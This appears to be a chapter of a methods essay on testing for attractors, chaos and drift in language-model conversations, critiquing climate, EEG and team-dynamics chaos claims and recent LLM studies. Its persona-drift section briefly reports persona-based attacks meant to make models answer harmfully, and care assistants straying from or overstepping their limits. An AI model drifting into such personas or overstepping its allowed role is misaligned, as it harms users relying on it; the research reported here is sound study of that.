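The comparison with shuffled turns has a different flaw: a run can stay in each region for a long time and still fail the test. Without the rule about pairs more than three steps apart, shuffling would not change recurrence, because the same pairs would still be close. With the rule, shuffling tends to increase recurrence, because the real run has many of its close pairs among neighbouring turns, which the rule excludes. Suppose a run spends twenty turns on one topic and the next twenty on another, and two turns count as close if they share a topic. About 41% of the eligible pairs are close in the real run, compared with 49% on average after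 shuffling. Dwell would be a better statistic here, because stays last twenty turns in the real run and about two in a shuffled run.

No-feedback controls are more useful for testing convergence. The researcher can start runs from different openings, with and without feedback, and measure how far apart their late turns are. In the control, each run keeps responding to its own opening, so the runs remain apart unless the model's style alone makes them similar. If the runs with feedback end up closer together than the control runs, the accumulated conversation has contributed to their convergence.

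### Keeping the trend but removing the history

Neither shuffling nor a no-feedback control preserves a trend. If replies usually get shorter and warmer as a conversation goes on, real runs will differ from both baselines even if nothing specific to a run affects its course. Another form of independent regeneration would preserve the trend. A researcher can run many full conversations from the same opening, then splice together an artificial one by taking turn 1 from one run, turn 2 from another, and so on. Thirty runs of thirty turns yield thirty spliced conversations, with every turn used exactly once.

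If a real run's turns resemble one another more than the turns of a spliced conversation do, the run's own history matters. This would happen if runs from one opening each settled in one of several regions and stayed there. But if every run reaches the same attractor, the late turns of real and spliced conversations will look alike, so failing to reject the null does not count against a single shared attractor. Testing for one requires different openings and a no-feedback control.

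### Pseudo-conversations

Two instances of a model may sound alike late in a conversation because they influenced each other, or because they are the same model discussing the same topic. Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure whether two people's movements synchronise. Schoenherr, Paulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identification of movement synchrony* that a trend in both people's movements can produce a correlation unrelated to their interaction.

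Researchers can create comparison data by shuffling single measurements, shuffling longer segments, sliding one person's recording against the other's, or swapping participants between pairs. These methods differ in how strict they are and how long the recordings must be. *Dyadic nonverbal synchrony during pre and post music therapy interventions*, which studied 11 pairs, swapped participants because the recordings were too short to provide enough different shuffles of segments. Sliding also provides too few different versions of a short conversation. In a thirty-turn self-conversation, each speaker has 15 messages, which allows only 14 shifts if messages that slide off the end return at the beginning. Even if the true alignment gives the highest similarity, the chance of this under the null hypothesis is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, so the test can never reach the 5% level.

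*Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* used phase-randomised surrogates, 100 for each person in each condition. These preserve how each signal correlates with its own past but remove the alignment between the two people. They do not preserve trends, so a shared trend could still look like synchrony.

Swapping participants between runs preserves trends and works well for self-conversations. The researcher pairs the first speaker's messages from one run with the second speaker's from another, matching them by turn number, and measures how similar they are. The runs should share an opening, or the swap also changes the topic. With twenty runs, the researcher can randomly reassign all the second speakers 19 times and rank the true pairs' average similarity against the averages from the 19 reassignments. If the true pairs have the highest average, a common topic,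 style or trend doesn't fully explain the similarity, and something in the particular exchange made the speakers alike.

That result would not show that the influence went both ways, since one instance might just follow the other. To investigate this, a researcher can replay the second speaker's messages from an old run to a new instance of the first speaker, which then receives realistic messages but cannot affect them. If a late ritual such as mutual thanks becomes weaker, the two-way exchange may have helped sustain it, although replayed messages that don't fit the new replies could also weaken it. If the ritual is just as strong, the result is ambiguous, because the old messages already contain the thanks and the new instance may only be answering politely.

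| Null model | What it preserves | Explanation that a rejection removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled turns | The messages of one run | The mix of messages produces the pattern in any order |
| Shuffled blocks of turns | The messages and their short-range order | Neighbouring turns resemble each other |
| Iterated Fourier surrogates | The values and, nearly, their autocorrelation | A stationary, linear Gaussian process, possibly with distorted measurements |
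| No-feedback generation | The opening and the model's style | The model would produce the pattern from the opening alone |
| Independent regeneration, spliced by turn number | The opening and the typical trend | All runs follow the same course, whatever happens in each one |
| Pseudo-conversations from the same opening | Each speaker's own sequence of messages | The speakers share a model, a topic and a trend |
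| Replayed partner | A realistic sequence of incoming messages | One speaker's reactions are enough, without influence in both directions |

Rejecting a null model rules out an explanation only if the test statistic is sensitive to the relevant difference and the loop and its control differ in no other way. Both should use the same model version, temperature, instructions and reply length. None of these tests disturbs a run, so none can show that a run would return to its earlier behavior after a disturbance.

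### One conversation is one observation

Twenty conversations of thirty turns contain 600 turns, but far fewer independent observations. If any two turns in the same run have a correlation of ρ, and each run has m turns, then n turns are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.5, the 600 turns are worth 39. With ρ = 0.9, they are worth 22, barely more than the number of conversations. A test that treats every turn as separate evidence can therefore report a highly significant difference that comes from one or two unusual runs.

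The simplest remedy is to compute one number per conversation and compare conversations. For example, a researcher with three loops and three no-feedback controls can compare the observed difference between the groups with the difference under every possible division of the six runs into two groups of three. There are 20 divisions, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 5%, which occurs only if all three loops score higher than all three controls. With ten of each, there are 184,756 divisions, and the test can detect a difference even if some controls score higher than some loops.

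Conversations may not be independent either if they start from similar openings. For each of the first three loops in the table of recurrence, Kaplanski ran 1,350 conversations, using 15 families of 30 openings and three runs per opening. He then trained a classifier to predict, from a run's position after ten steps, which of twelve clusters it would end in. For the paraphrase loop, the classifier was right 90% of the time when it was tested on families included in its training data, but only 60% of the time on new families, so much of the loop's apparent predictability came from recognising the family. For the loop that continues a text, accuracy fell only from 80% to 73%.

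The right unit therefore depends on the claim. Many runs from one opening can show how conversations with that opening usually end. A claim about new kinds of openings needs many families of openings, and for that purpose Kaplanski has 15 observations, not 1,350. A claim about language models in general needs several models, however many conversations each has produced.

### Trying many statistics

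A researcher can describe the same conversations with recurrence, dwell, dimension and other measures, each with its own settings. If twelve independent statistics each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of statistics. A one-sided rank test then needs 239 surrogates instead of 19, because the data must rank first among 240 series.

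This correction is stricter than necessary if the statistics are closely related. The researcher can instead put all the series, real and surrogate, on a common scale for each statistic, keep only each series' most extreme value, and rank the real series against the surrogates by that value. This ranking accounts for testing several statistics because every surrogate had as many chances as the real series to produce an extreme value.

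The settings of a measure are also analytic choices. Schoenherr and colleagues tried 600 configurations of their synchrony measures on clips that people had rated. Of these, 76 identified the right intervals well when the synchrony was artificial, but only two did so acceptably when real movements were isolated from the rest of the interaction. In complete natural interactions, agreement with the human raters was low. Someone who tried hundreds of configurations on the data of interest and reported the best one would probably find synchrony whether or not it existed.

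Schreiber and Schmitz recommend choosing the statistic on some data sets and testing it on others. They warn that reading the literature about a data set can bias the choice, because other people have already searched that data for patterns. Researchers who study conversations can follow the recommendation and avoid this bias by exploring one batch of runs, writing down the statistic, settings and null model, and then generating a new batch for the test.

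## Claims of chaos, from climate records to language models

From the 1980s on, researchers used dimension estimates and Lyapunov exponents to report low-dimensional chaos in ice ages, brain waves and business meetings, but later work overturned each report. Some researchers now report chaos in language models, partly using the same methods.

### A climate attractor

Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) looked for an attractor in a sediment core from the equatorial Pacific floor. The oxygen isotopes in each layer give an estimate of how much ice covered the Earth when the layer formed. The record covers about a million years and swings irregularly between cold and warm periods, with major ice ages about 100,000 years apart on average.

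Nicolis and Nicolis turned the ice record into delay vectors of increasing length and estimated the correlation dimension at each length. The estimate should stop rising if the climate is deterministic and has a low-dimensional attractor, as they explain in *Nonlinear dynamic systems in the geosciences* (1991). It levelled off at about 3.1, so they concluded that long-term climate change was chaotic and that a model of it would need at least four variables. They also found a positive Lyapunov exponent, which limited prediction to roughly 30,000 years.

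Peter Grassberger, one of the two inventors of the dimension estimate, replied in *Do Climatic Attractors Exist?* (1986). As Theiler and colleagues recount, he used a simple linear random process to generate a series that mimicked properties of the climate record. The core supplied only about 180 measurements, which Nicolis and Nicolis interpolated to 500 points. Interpolation adds points along smooth curves between the measurements but no new information. The strict rule of 42^D points would require more than 100,000 points for a dimension of 3.1. The lenient limit of 2 log₁₀ N allows dimensions up to 4.5 for 180 points, so an unreliable estimate can pass it.

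Crucifix, De Saedeleer and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronisation on Astronomical Forcing*, also blame dating errors and changes in the climate's behaviour over time. Delay vectors need measurements evenly spaced in time, but a core records depth, which researchers have to convert into age. In their 1991 article, Nicolis and Nicolis urge extreme care in treating depth as a clock, because travel times vary greatly in their model of particles moving down through sediment. Yet in the same article they repeat the dimension of 3.1 and the conclusion that the climate has a chaotic attractor, without citing Grassberger's reply.

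Edward Lorenz, whose simplified weather model made chaos famous, offered another explanation for low estimates in *Dimension of Weather and Climate Attractors* (1991). He suggested that the climate may consist of many weakly connected subsystems. A short record of one quantity could then reflect only that quantity's subsystem. Similarly, reply length in a conversation might follow a simple pattern while the subject matter does not.

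A different idea from the same research lasted better. In the early 1980s, Nicolis and Nicolis had also modelled the climate as a system with two stable temperatures and random fluctuations that occasionally push it from one to the other. The average wait for such a jump grows as

e^(2ΔU/q²)

where ΔU is the height of the barrier between the states and q² is the variance of the fluctuations. Halving the variance squares this factor. Small periodic changes in the Earth's orbit can then set the rhythm of the jumps, an effect called stochastic resonance. In the terms used for conversations, each climate is a metastable state.

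Crucifix and colleagues credit this early work with starting a productive field, even though the dimension estimate failed. Their model has two variables and is driven by changes in the Earth's orbit. With the settings that match the ice record, runs started from different states 700,000 years ago eventually follow one of two histories under the same orbital changes.

### Noise with a finite dimension

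The argument for a climate attractor assumed that a random process would not produce a dimension estimate that levels off. Osborne and Provenzale disproved this in *Finite Correlation Dimension for Stochastic Systems with Power-Law Spectra* (1989). They added up waves with random phases, giving the wave of frequency f a power proportional to 1/f^α. This is called coloured noise, and its slow waves are stronger than its fast ones. For α between 1 and 3, its estimated dimension levels off at

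D = 2/(α − 1)

| α | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.65 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 |

Noise with α = 1.65 therefore has the same apparent dimension as the ice record, although it follows no deterministic rule.

A random walk, for which α = 2, shows why. The walk takes about ε² steps to move a distance ε. If it rarely returns to places it has left, the points within ε of a given point are mostly from the roughly ε² steps before and after it. The number of close pairs is then proportional to ε², which gives a slope of 2 however long the delay vectors are. The estimate therefore describes the roughness of a single path rather than the shape of an attractor.

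A conversation that drifts slowly from topic to topic could produce the same result. A researcher can check how many turns separate the points in each close pair. If nearly all the pairs come from neighbouring turns, the conversation has not returned to earlier regions often enough to give a meaningful estimate of its dimension.

### Brain waves

In the mid-1980s, Agnessa Babloyantz and colleagues reported chaos in electroencephalograms (EEGs), scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They estimated dimensions between about 4 and 5 for some stages of sleep. Other researchers soon found low dimensions in waking EEGs, and some hoped to use the measure to track mental effort or diagnose illness.

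Rapp, who had taken part in some of the earlier work, revisited such findings with Theiler in *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram* (1996). They used an improved dimension algorithm and surrogate data, and concluded that the original signs of low dimension came from autocorrelation, the problem that a Theiler window addresses.

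David Ruelle, who helped introduce the term "strange attractor", had already warned about such estimates in *Deterministic Chaos: The Science and the Fiction* (1990). He argued that researchers should not believe an estimated dimension unless it is well below the limit of 2 log₁₀ N, which is 6 for N = 1,000 points.

### Where nonlinearity held up

The EEG research did produce a better-supported result. In *Indications of nonlinear deterministic and finite-dimensional structures in time series of brain electrical activity*, Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues (2001) discarded segments that were clearly not stationary, then compared five kinds of recording with iterated surrogates. Recordings from healthy volunteers with their eyes open were compatible with a linear Gaussian process. Recordings from inside the brains of epilepsy patients during seizures departed from it most strongly, and the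 other kinds fell in between.

This comparison is more convincing than a single dimension estimate, because the same method found little nonlinearity in healthy volunteers and a lot during seizures. If the result were due to smooth signals or short records, the method should have found similar nonlinearity in the volunteers. However, finding nonlinearity does not establish that a seizure is chaotic.

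Bradley and Kantz describe a different kind of success, predicting a ball's path on a roulette wheel, which they count among the most spectacular uses of nonlinear time-series analysis. The physics of a rolling ball gives good reason to expect a simple deterministic rule, and each new spin tests the prediction. Researchers who claimed to find climate attractors had no similarly good reason to expect a simple rule, and they couldn't repeat the ice ages to test their claims.

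### A Lorenz model of business meetings

The dispute closest to language-model conversations concerned talk in business teams. In *The Complex Dynamics of High Performance Teams* (1999), Marcial Losada described meetings of 60 management teams. Observers had coded what people said as positive or negative, as asking or arguing, and as focused on the group or on others. He then modelled the teams with the equations that Lorenz had used for a heated fluid:

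dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

In the fluid model, r represents the strength of the heating. Losada used r for a team's "connectivity" and z for its "emotional space". He kept σ = 10 and b = 8/3 from standard demonstrations of the fluid model.

With these constants, the equations have a steady state at z = r − 1, which stays stable until r reaches

σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1) = 24.7368

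At that point z is 23.7368. Losada converted emotional space into a ratio of positive to negative statements by subtracting 16 and dividing by b, which gives 2.9013. In *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* (2005), Fredrickson and Losada presented this number as a threshold for human flourishing. They supported it with emotion reports from 188 people over 28 days. The average ratio was above 2.9 among participants they classed as flourishing and below 2.9 among the others.

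In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (2013), Brown, Sokal and Friedman found no justification for assuming that emotions in a team obey these equations, or that constants chosen for a fluid apply to people. The threshold's four decimal places reflected the precision of the arithmetic, not any measurement of people. If b were 2 instead of 8/3, the same calculation would give a threshold of 2.21, and with b = 3 it would give 3.22.

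The journal withdrew the mathematical model and its predicted ratios in 2013. Fredrickson continued to defend the simpler finding that people who are doing well report more positive emotions relative to negative ones. That association doesn't require a threshold, an attractor or chaos. The reports didn't confirm the threshold either, since any number between the two groups' averages would have separated them equally well.

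### Chaos in a reasoning model

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) make a much more direct case, because they can disturb their system and run it again. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added a tiny random vector to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, then compared the disturbed run with others. They used greedy decoding so that random sampling could not make the runs diverge.

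In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical text. The disturbance was visible only in the model's internal numbers, and the measured distance sometimes shrank. Then one run picked a different token, and the two texts quickly separated until the distance reached its ceiling. An exponential curve usually fit this pattern poorly. Jaca and colleagues therefore prefer to count the tokens before the first difference, and they acknowledge that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent.

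Greedy decoding can produce such jumps without chaos. If the model's scores for the two best tokens are almost equal, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, much as 0.499 and 0.501 round to different whole numbers. The next input then contains a different token, and the two texts may diverge. Chaos would also require distances to grow exponentially while they are still small.

Changing the size of the disturbance could help to tell the two explanations apart. In a chaotic system, a disturbance of size δ takes about

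(1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

steps to reach a noticeable size Δ. With an exponent λ of 0.1 per token, a disturbance ten times smaller would delay the separation by only 23 tokens. If the separation instead waits for a near-tie that the disturbance can reverse, a disturbance ten times smaller will find about a tenth as many suitable ties. A wait of 100 tokens would become about 1,000. The main experiments used disturbances between 0.00025 and 0.0005, a range too narrow for this test, and rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic set a lower limit. Higher-precision arithmetic would allow a wider range.

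In another experiment, Jaca and colleagues showed that disturbances can disappear. They restricted the model's attention, the mechanism through which earlier tokens influence later ones, to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they stayed together because identical new tokens filled the window before the disturbance could change any of them. With large windows, the altered prompt stayed in the window longer and the runs eventually separated.

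Chaos in the strict sense amplifies arbitrarily small differences. That cannot happen from one turn to the next in a chat where the software passes on only text. If a disturbance inside the model changes no token, the next turn starts from exactly the same state as it would have without the disturbance.

### Comparisons that are too easy

The evidence for a low dimension has a problem also seen in the EEG studies. Jaca and colleagues estimated the correlation dimension of the model's internal states and compared the last layer with the first layer and with random vectors. The first layer resembled the random vectors, while the last layer showed more structure. They interpret this as consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos, but don't treat the estimate as an exact dimension.

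Random vectors have no order, and neighbouring ones don't resemble each other, so almost any meaningful text will look structured beside them. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a surrogate-data test, and the formula for the correlation sum includes pairs of neighbouring tokens. A better comparison would be to feed the same model a text that someone else wrote and measure the same layer. Du and Tanaka-Ishii's estimates for existing encyclopedia articles show that a moderately low dimension can come from the text and the way a model represents it, without any feedback.

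Jaca and colleagues also turned on sampling at temperature 0.6 and found that the structure in the last layer became less clear. They see this as support for deterministic chaos. But sampling also changes the text, and greedy decoding often makes small models repeat themselves. Repetition alone could lower the estimated dimension, so a fair comparison would need texts that are equally repetitive.

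The visual evidence is even weaker. The recurrence plots of the last layer contain many short diagonal lines, which Jaca and colleagues compare with those of Lorenz's chaotic system. But some of the striped and grid-like patterns came from numbered lists and repeated templates in the output. A phase-randomised or block-shuffled series might also produce short diagonal lines, and without one for comparison there is no way to judge how unusual these lines are.

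Their best-supported findings concern what happens inside the network. The attention and feed-forward blocks can both enlarge small differences, while normalisation, which rescales the numbers between blocks, counteracts this. A disturbance typically grew in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. The block-by-block results also held for a second model, Phi-4-mini, but the comparison of generated texts used only one model.

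Growth across layers is different from growth over a conversation. A Lyapunov exponent applies to a rule that a system repeats, but a token passes through each of the model's 28 layers only once, and each layer has its own weights. The same distinction applies to the "quasi-Lyapunov exponents" that Li, Leng and colleagues proposed in 2025, which measure sensitivity from layer to layer, according to Jaca and colleagues. Li's group argues that reasoning arises from a chaotic process of extracting information. Layer-to-layer measures may help describe a network, but they can't show how two conversations will separate over many turns.

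### Committees that disagree with themselves

In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five model instances discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. After each message, the instance that wrote it divided its support among the available options, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They used 12 scenarios on subjects such as immigration, health and climate, and aimed for 20 runs of each set-up.

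Some committees consisted of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, and others mixed models from four companies. In some committees, each member also had a role, such as bringing the views together (the Chair) or defending individual rights. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but the runs still differed because the companies' servers do not always perform calculations in exactly the same way. When the researchers sent the same prompt 20 times, the text and the stated preferences varied in roughly 40 to 50% of trials.

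To measure how fast the runs separated, Shimao and colleagues calculated D(t), the average distance between the committees' preferences at round t. They then fitted a straight line to its logarithm over rounds 3 to 20 and called the slope an empirical Lyapunov exponent. A positive slope, they wrote, indicates exponential divergence. For a scenario about health insurance, the results were:

| Committee | Fitted exponent | Growth from round 3 to round 20 | Power of t with the same fitted slope |
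|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 0.22 |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times | 0.53 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 0.93 |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times | 0.51 |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. They show that the distances grew very little and that non-exponential growth would give the same slopes.

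### Exponential growth or a random walk

Suppose the distance between runs grows as a power of the round number:

D(t) = c · t^p

The logarithm of a quantity that grows as c · t^p is ln c + p · ln t, which keeps rising, so a straight line fitted to it against t must have a positive slope. An ordinary least-squares fit over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.102p, so linear growth (p = 1) produces an apparent exponent of 0.102, and growth proportional to √t produces 0.051.

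A random walk would produce the √t case. Two of the committees in the table have exponents of 0.0519 and 0.0541, almost exactly the value for a random walk. The mixed committee without roles has an exponent slightly below the value for linear growth, and the committee of identical models without roles has one well below the random-walk value. These matches don't prove that the committees followed random walks, but they show that a positive slope does not establish exponential growth.

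A straight line can fit the logarithm of the distance well even when growth is not exponential. If the distance follows a power law exactly, the line still explains about 94% of the variation over these 18 rounds. Fitting the early and late rounds separately is more informative, because exponential growth has the same slope in both halves, whereas √t growth has a slope of about 0.078 over rounds 3 to 11 and 0.032 over rounds 12 to 20. The later slope can also fall because the distance is approaching its ceiling, so a decline does not rule out an earlier exponential phase.

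There is good reason to expect something like a random walk, because a complete discussion requires 100 calls to a model and server variation can affect any of them. The runs therefore receive new, independent disturbances throughout, which can accumulate even if the committee doesn't amplify them. A Lyapunov exponent for a random system compares neighbouring states that receive the same random shocks, whereas two runs on a company's servers receive different ones.

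Shimao and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the rounds within each run. For one immigration scenario, the real slope was far above the slopes of the shuffled runs. But shuffling removes every trend, so the test rejects only the hypothesis that the distance has no trend, and linear or √t growth would also pass it easily.

A second test ran 30 continuations from the same committee state and subtracted the initial distance between them from their later average distance. The initial distance was zero, so the result would be positive whenever sampling made the continuations differ, as expected at the temperature of 0.7. The test shows that the same state can lead to different continuations, but it does not support the stated conclusion that the system has "a rich local attractor landscape".

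### What survives of the committee results

The committees were certainly unreliable. In the immigration scenario, even at temperature 0, 45% of the runs by one-model committees with roles ended in a decision other than the most common one. That matters to anyone using such a committee for policy advice, regardless of the growth law.

The fitted slope can also still be used to compare instability between conditions. In the same scenario, removing the Chair's instructions lowered the slope from 0.0838 to 0.0304. In each of four scenarios, the slope fell when the agents could see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15. But the effect of roles varied greatly between scenarios. In committees of GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, roles raised the slope in six of the twelve scenarios and lowered it in the other six.

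The evidence on wording is weaker. Shimao and colleagues wrote the immigration scenario in six ways that preserved its meaning and ran each version once. Four committees chose one option and two chose another. The researchers conclude that surface wording affects the decision. But 45% of runs with one fixed wording also departed from the most common decision, so a four-to-two split would be unsurprising even without rewording.

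They define "chaotic dynamics" more narrowly than the title suggests. They say the exponent should be read as an instability index for a committee whose inner workings they cannot observe, and they don't claim that all such committees are chaotic. Two of the three authors dropped the word "chaotic" from the title of their follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), where they say the separation they observe is "not an asymptotic-chaos claim".

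### Sensitivity without a claim of chaos

The follow-up removes server variation by running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model locally with greedy decoding. Without a disturbance, all 1,280 test calls reproduced the original tokens exactly, as did 16 continuations run to the end of a discussion, so any difference that appears after a disturbance must be caused by it.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai disturbed the model's internal vector at a single point and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. They compared near-ties, where the two best tokens had similar scores, with positions where one token was far ahead. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (about 12%) at near-ties and in none of 2,560 trials at the other positions. Both totals include some trials with no disturbance. The largest disturbances were as big as the internal vector. With disturbances of at most a tenth of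 that size, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties and still in none at the other positions.

The direction of the disturbance mattered too. At the same positions and with disturbances of the same size, the text changed in 43% of trials when the disturbance pushed the two scores together and in 2.5% when it pushed them apart. This supports the near-tie explanation, which could account for the long identical stretches and sudden jumps that Jaca and colleagues saw in another model.

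A changed token did not always change the discussion's outcome. The researchers continued 15 discussions after such a change, and the text remained different in all of them. The committee's preferences or decision changed in four, and its final decision changed in three. The researchers had selected cases in which the text had already changed, so these numbers do not measure how often a random disturbance would alter a decision.

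The undisturbed runs were identical, so the differences among the disturbed runs show real sensitivity, however the distance between runs grows. This sensitivity is compatible with an attractor, since 12 of the 15 altered discussions still reached the original decision. Testing whether an attractor brought them there would require starting discussions from different initial preferences and checking whether they also reached that decision.

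## Persona drift

Studies have found that persona drift can either weaken or strengthen the assigned role. When Leins and colleagues simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the symptoms faded as the conversation went on. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), the symptoms got stronger, with questionnaire scores rising over nine exchanges of neutral talk in four of five models. Anyone who claims that a persona drifts into an attractor therefore has to specify where that attractor is.

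Most studies of persona drift report that a score changes over the course of a conversation. Some report a plateau, where the score stops changing. Very few test for an attractor, which requires disturbing the conversation and checking whether the score returns.

### Several quantities with one name

According to Ko and Geiping, Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *SPASM* adapted Li and colleagues' method of asking the same probe questions before and during a conversation. It tested 50 personas in three conversations each, up to 20 messages long, with questions about their concerns, emotions and motivations. The answers gradually moved away from the originals, which is evidence of a trend.

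*SPASM* also shows that drift depends on how the software presents the transcript. In one version, each model saw the earlier messages under standard role labels. In the other, the labels identified each message as the model's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the second version reduced average drift by 0.02 to 0.04 in cosine distance, and had a much larger effect on echoing, where one speaker takes over the other's role. Human annotators found echoing in 82% of the conversations they checked with standard labels and in none of those with the new labels. Because the model was the same in both versions, a report of its drift should state which labels were used.

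*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" to mean the user's profile rather than the assistant's character. The paper's system keeps a probability for each possible value of a preference, and drift is the probability it gives to values other than the one the user established. In a test with ambiguous and conflicting remarks, drift averaged 10.1% with this method and 12.6% with the best alternative.

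They also analyse a system that accepts every remark as evidence. If misleading remarks keep arriving, the log odds of the correct value fall linearly with the number of turns, and nothing counteracts the fall. A plot of the measured error would still show a plateau near 100%, even though the log odds keep falling at the same rate. Suppose there are two possible values and the log odds start at 3 and fall by 0.5 per turn. The error is 5% at the start, 50% after six turns, 95% after twelve and 99.8% after eighteen.

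Drift can also come and go. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 sessions in which an assistant sometimes strayed from its function or overstepped its limits. In physical wellness sessions, the share of drifting turns rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60 and 70% of the way through, and was lower afterward. A study that stopped at the peak would have reported only the rise. The 455 drifting turns formed 214 episodes, averaging about two turns each. The assistants did not remain in a drifting state, although the session plan may have ended many of the episodes.

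### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measure drift inside the model. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Five sets of instructions and 240 questions produced 1,200 answers per character. A judge model identified the answers that were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations behind them at a middle layer of the network. This gave a vector for each role. They also computed an average for the model's ordinary answers as the Assistant. The axis is the difference:

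Assistant Axis = average Assistant vector − average role vector

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is higher when the model is closer to its usual Assistant character. When the researchers pushed activations towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models produced fewer harmful answers to prompts that tried to give them a malicious persona.

The test for drift used 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with one of three other models playing the user. In coding and writing conversations, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they ended much further from the Assistant. This contrast appeared in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

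Each turn's average covers only the conversations that lasted that long, and the researchers dropped a turn only if fewer than ten conversations remained. Later averages can therefore shift because some conversations have ended, even if the remaining ones don't change. Following only the conversations that reached turn 15 would avoid this problem.

The model may move because of the conversation's history or simply because the user asks stranger questions. Lu and colleagues predicted each reply's position from the text embedding of the preceding user message. The message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

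The low figure for changes is consistent with this. If the latest message completely determined the position, and the positions of neighbouring replies had a correlation of 0.8, the latest message would still explain only about 10% of the variation in changes, because each change depends just as much on the previous message.

If the latest user message mostly determines the model's position on the axis, a trend along the axis mainly follows the user's questions. However, the simulated user wrote those questions in response to the model's earlier replies, so the earlier conversation may still affect the model indirectly. One way to test whether the accumulated transcript also has a direct effect is to give the model the late messages without the preceding conversation. If its replies are just as far from the Assistant, the shift did not depend on having the transcript in context.

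Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen value. It reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. Because capping blocks drift directly, its success is not evidence that the model tends to return to the Assistant on its own.

### Personal questions in the middle of coding

The assistant persona looks less stable during coding in a newer study. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied long coding sessions at various points and asked the copies questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual reserved style. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. The drift gap is the control's score minus the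 session's.

On one session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all twelve points, the gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models varied even more in an extension from September 2026. Claude Opus 5 drifted most, with a gap of 1.20, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6's gap was close to zero.

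The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with personal questions. A model can stay in character during a task and still describe its preferences more freely afterwards. Even then, the models' answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed.

Ding and colleagues also followed Claude Sonnet 5 through 57 sessions. The drift plateaued early: it was already present at the first checkpoint and declined mildly afterwards. When the software replaced older turns with a summary, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average.

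The shift in answers is weak evidence for an attractor because shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much. Apparently, any long coding transcript has this effect, whatever the order of its turns. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read the same recorded Claude Code session, so its own replies never fed back into the conversation. The experiment therefore measured how models respond to a given context, not where a conversation goes when their replies shape it.

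The measured drift also depends on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed on whether the average was positive or negative. They did agree that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

### Sarcastic and cold styles

The nearest thing to convergence from different starting points comes from Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each and replayed them to three models. Each model answered every script once with an instruction to be sarcastic, once with an instruction to be cold and machine-like, and once with no added instruction. A judge model scored the replies on seven-point scales. The table shows the average distance between a styled reply and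 the same model's default reply to the same message:

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

All six distances fell, although Gemini became barely less sarcastic. The user's messages were scripted, so the user could not steer the model back to politeness. Comparing replies to the same message also controls for any trend in the script itself.

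The researchers measured the sarcastic style by harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness, and the cold style by empathy and human-likeness. The two styles therefore do not approach a single plateau from opposite sides, and a model could approach its default on each set of scales for a different reason.

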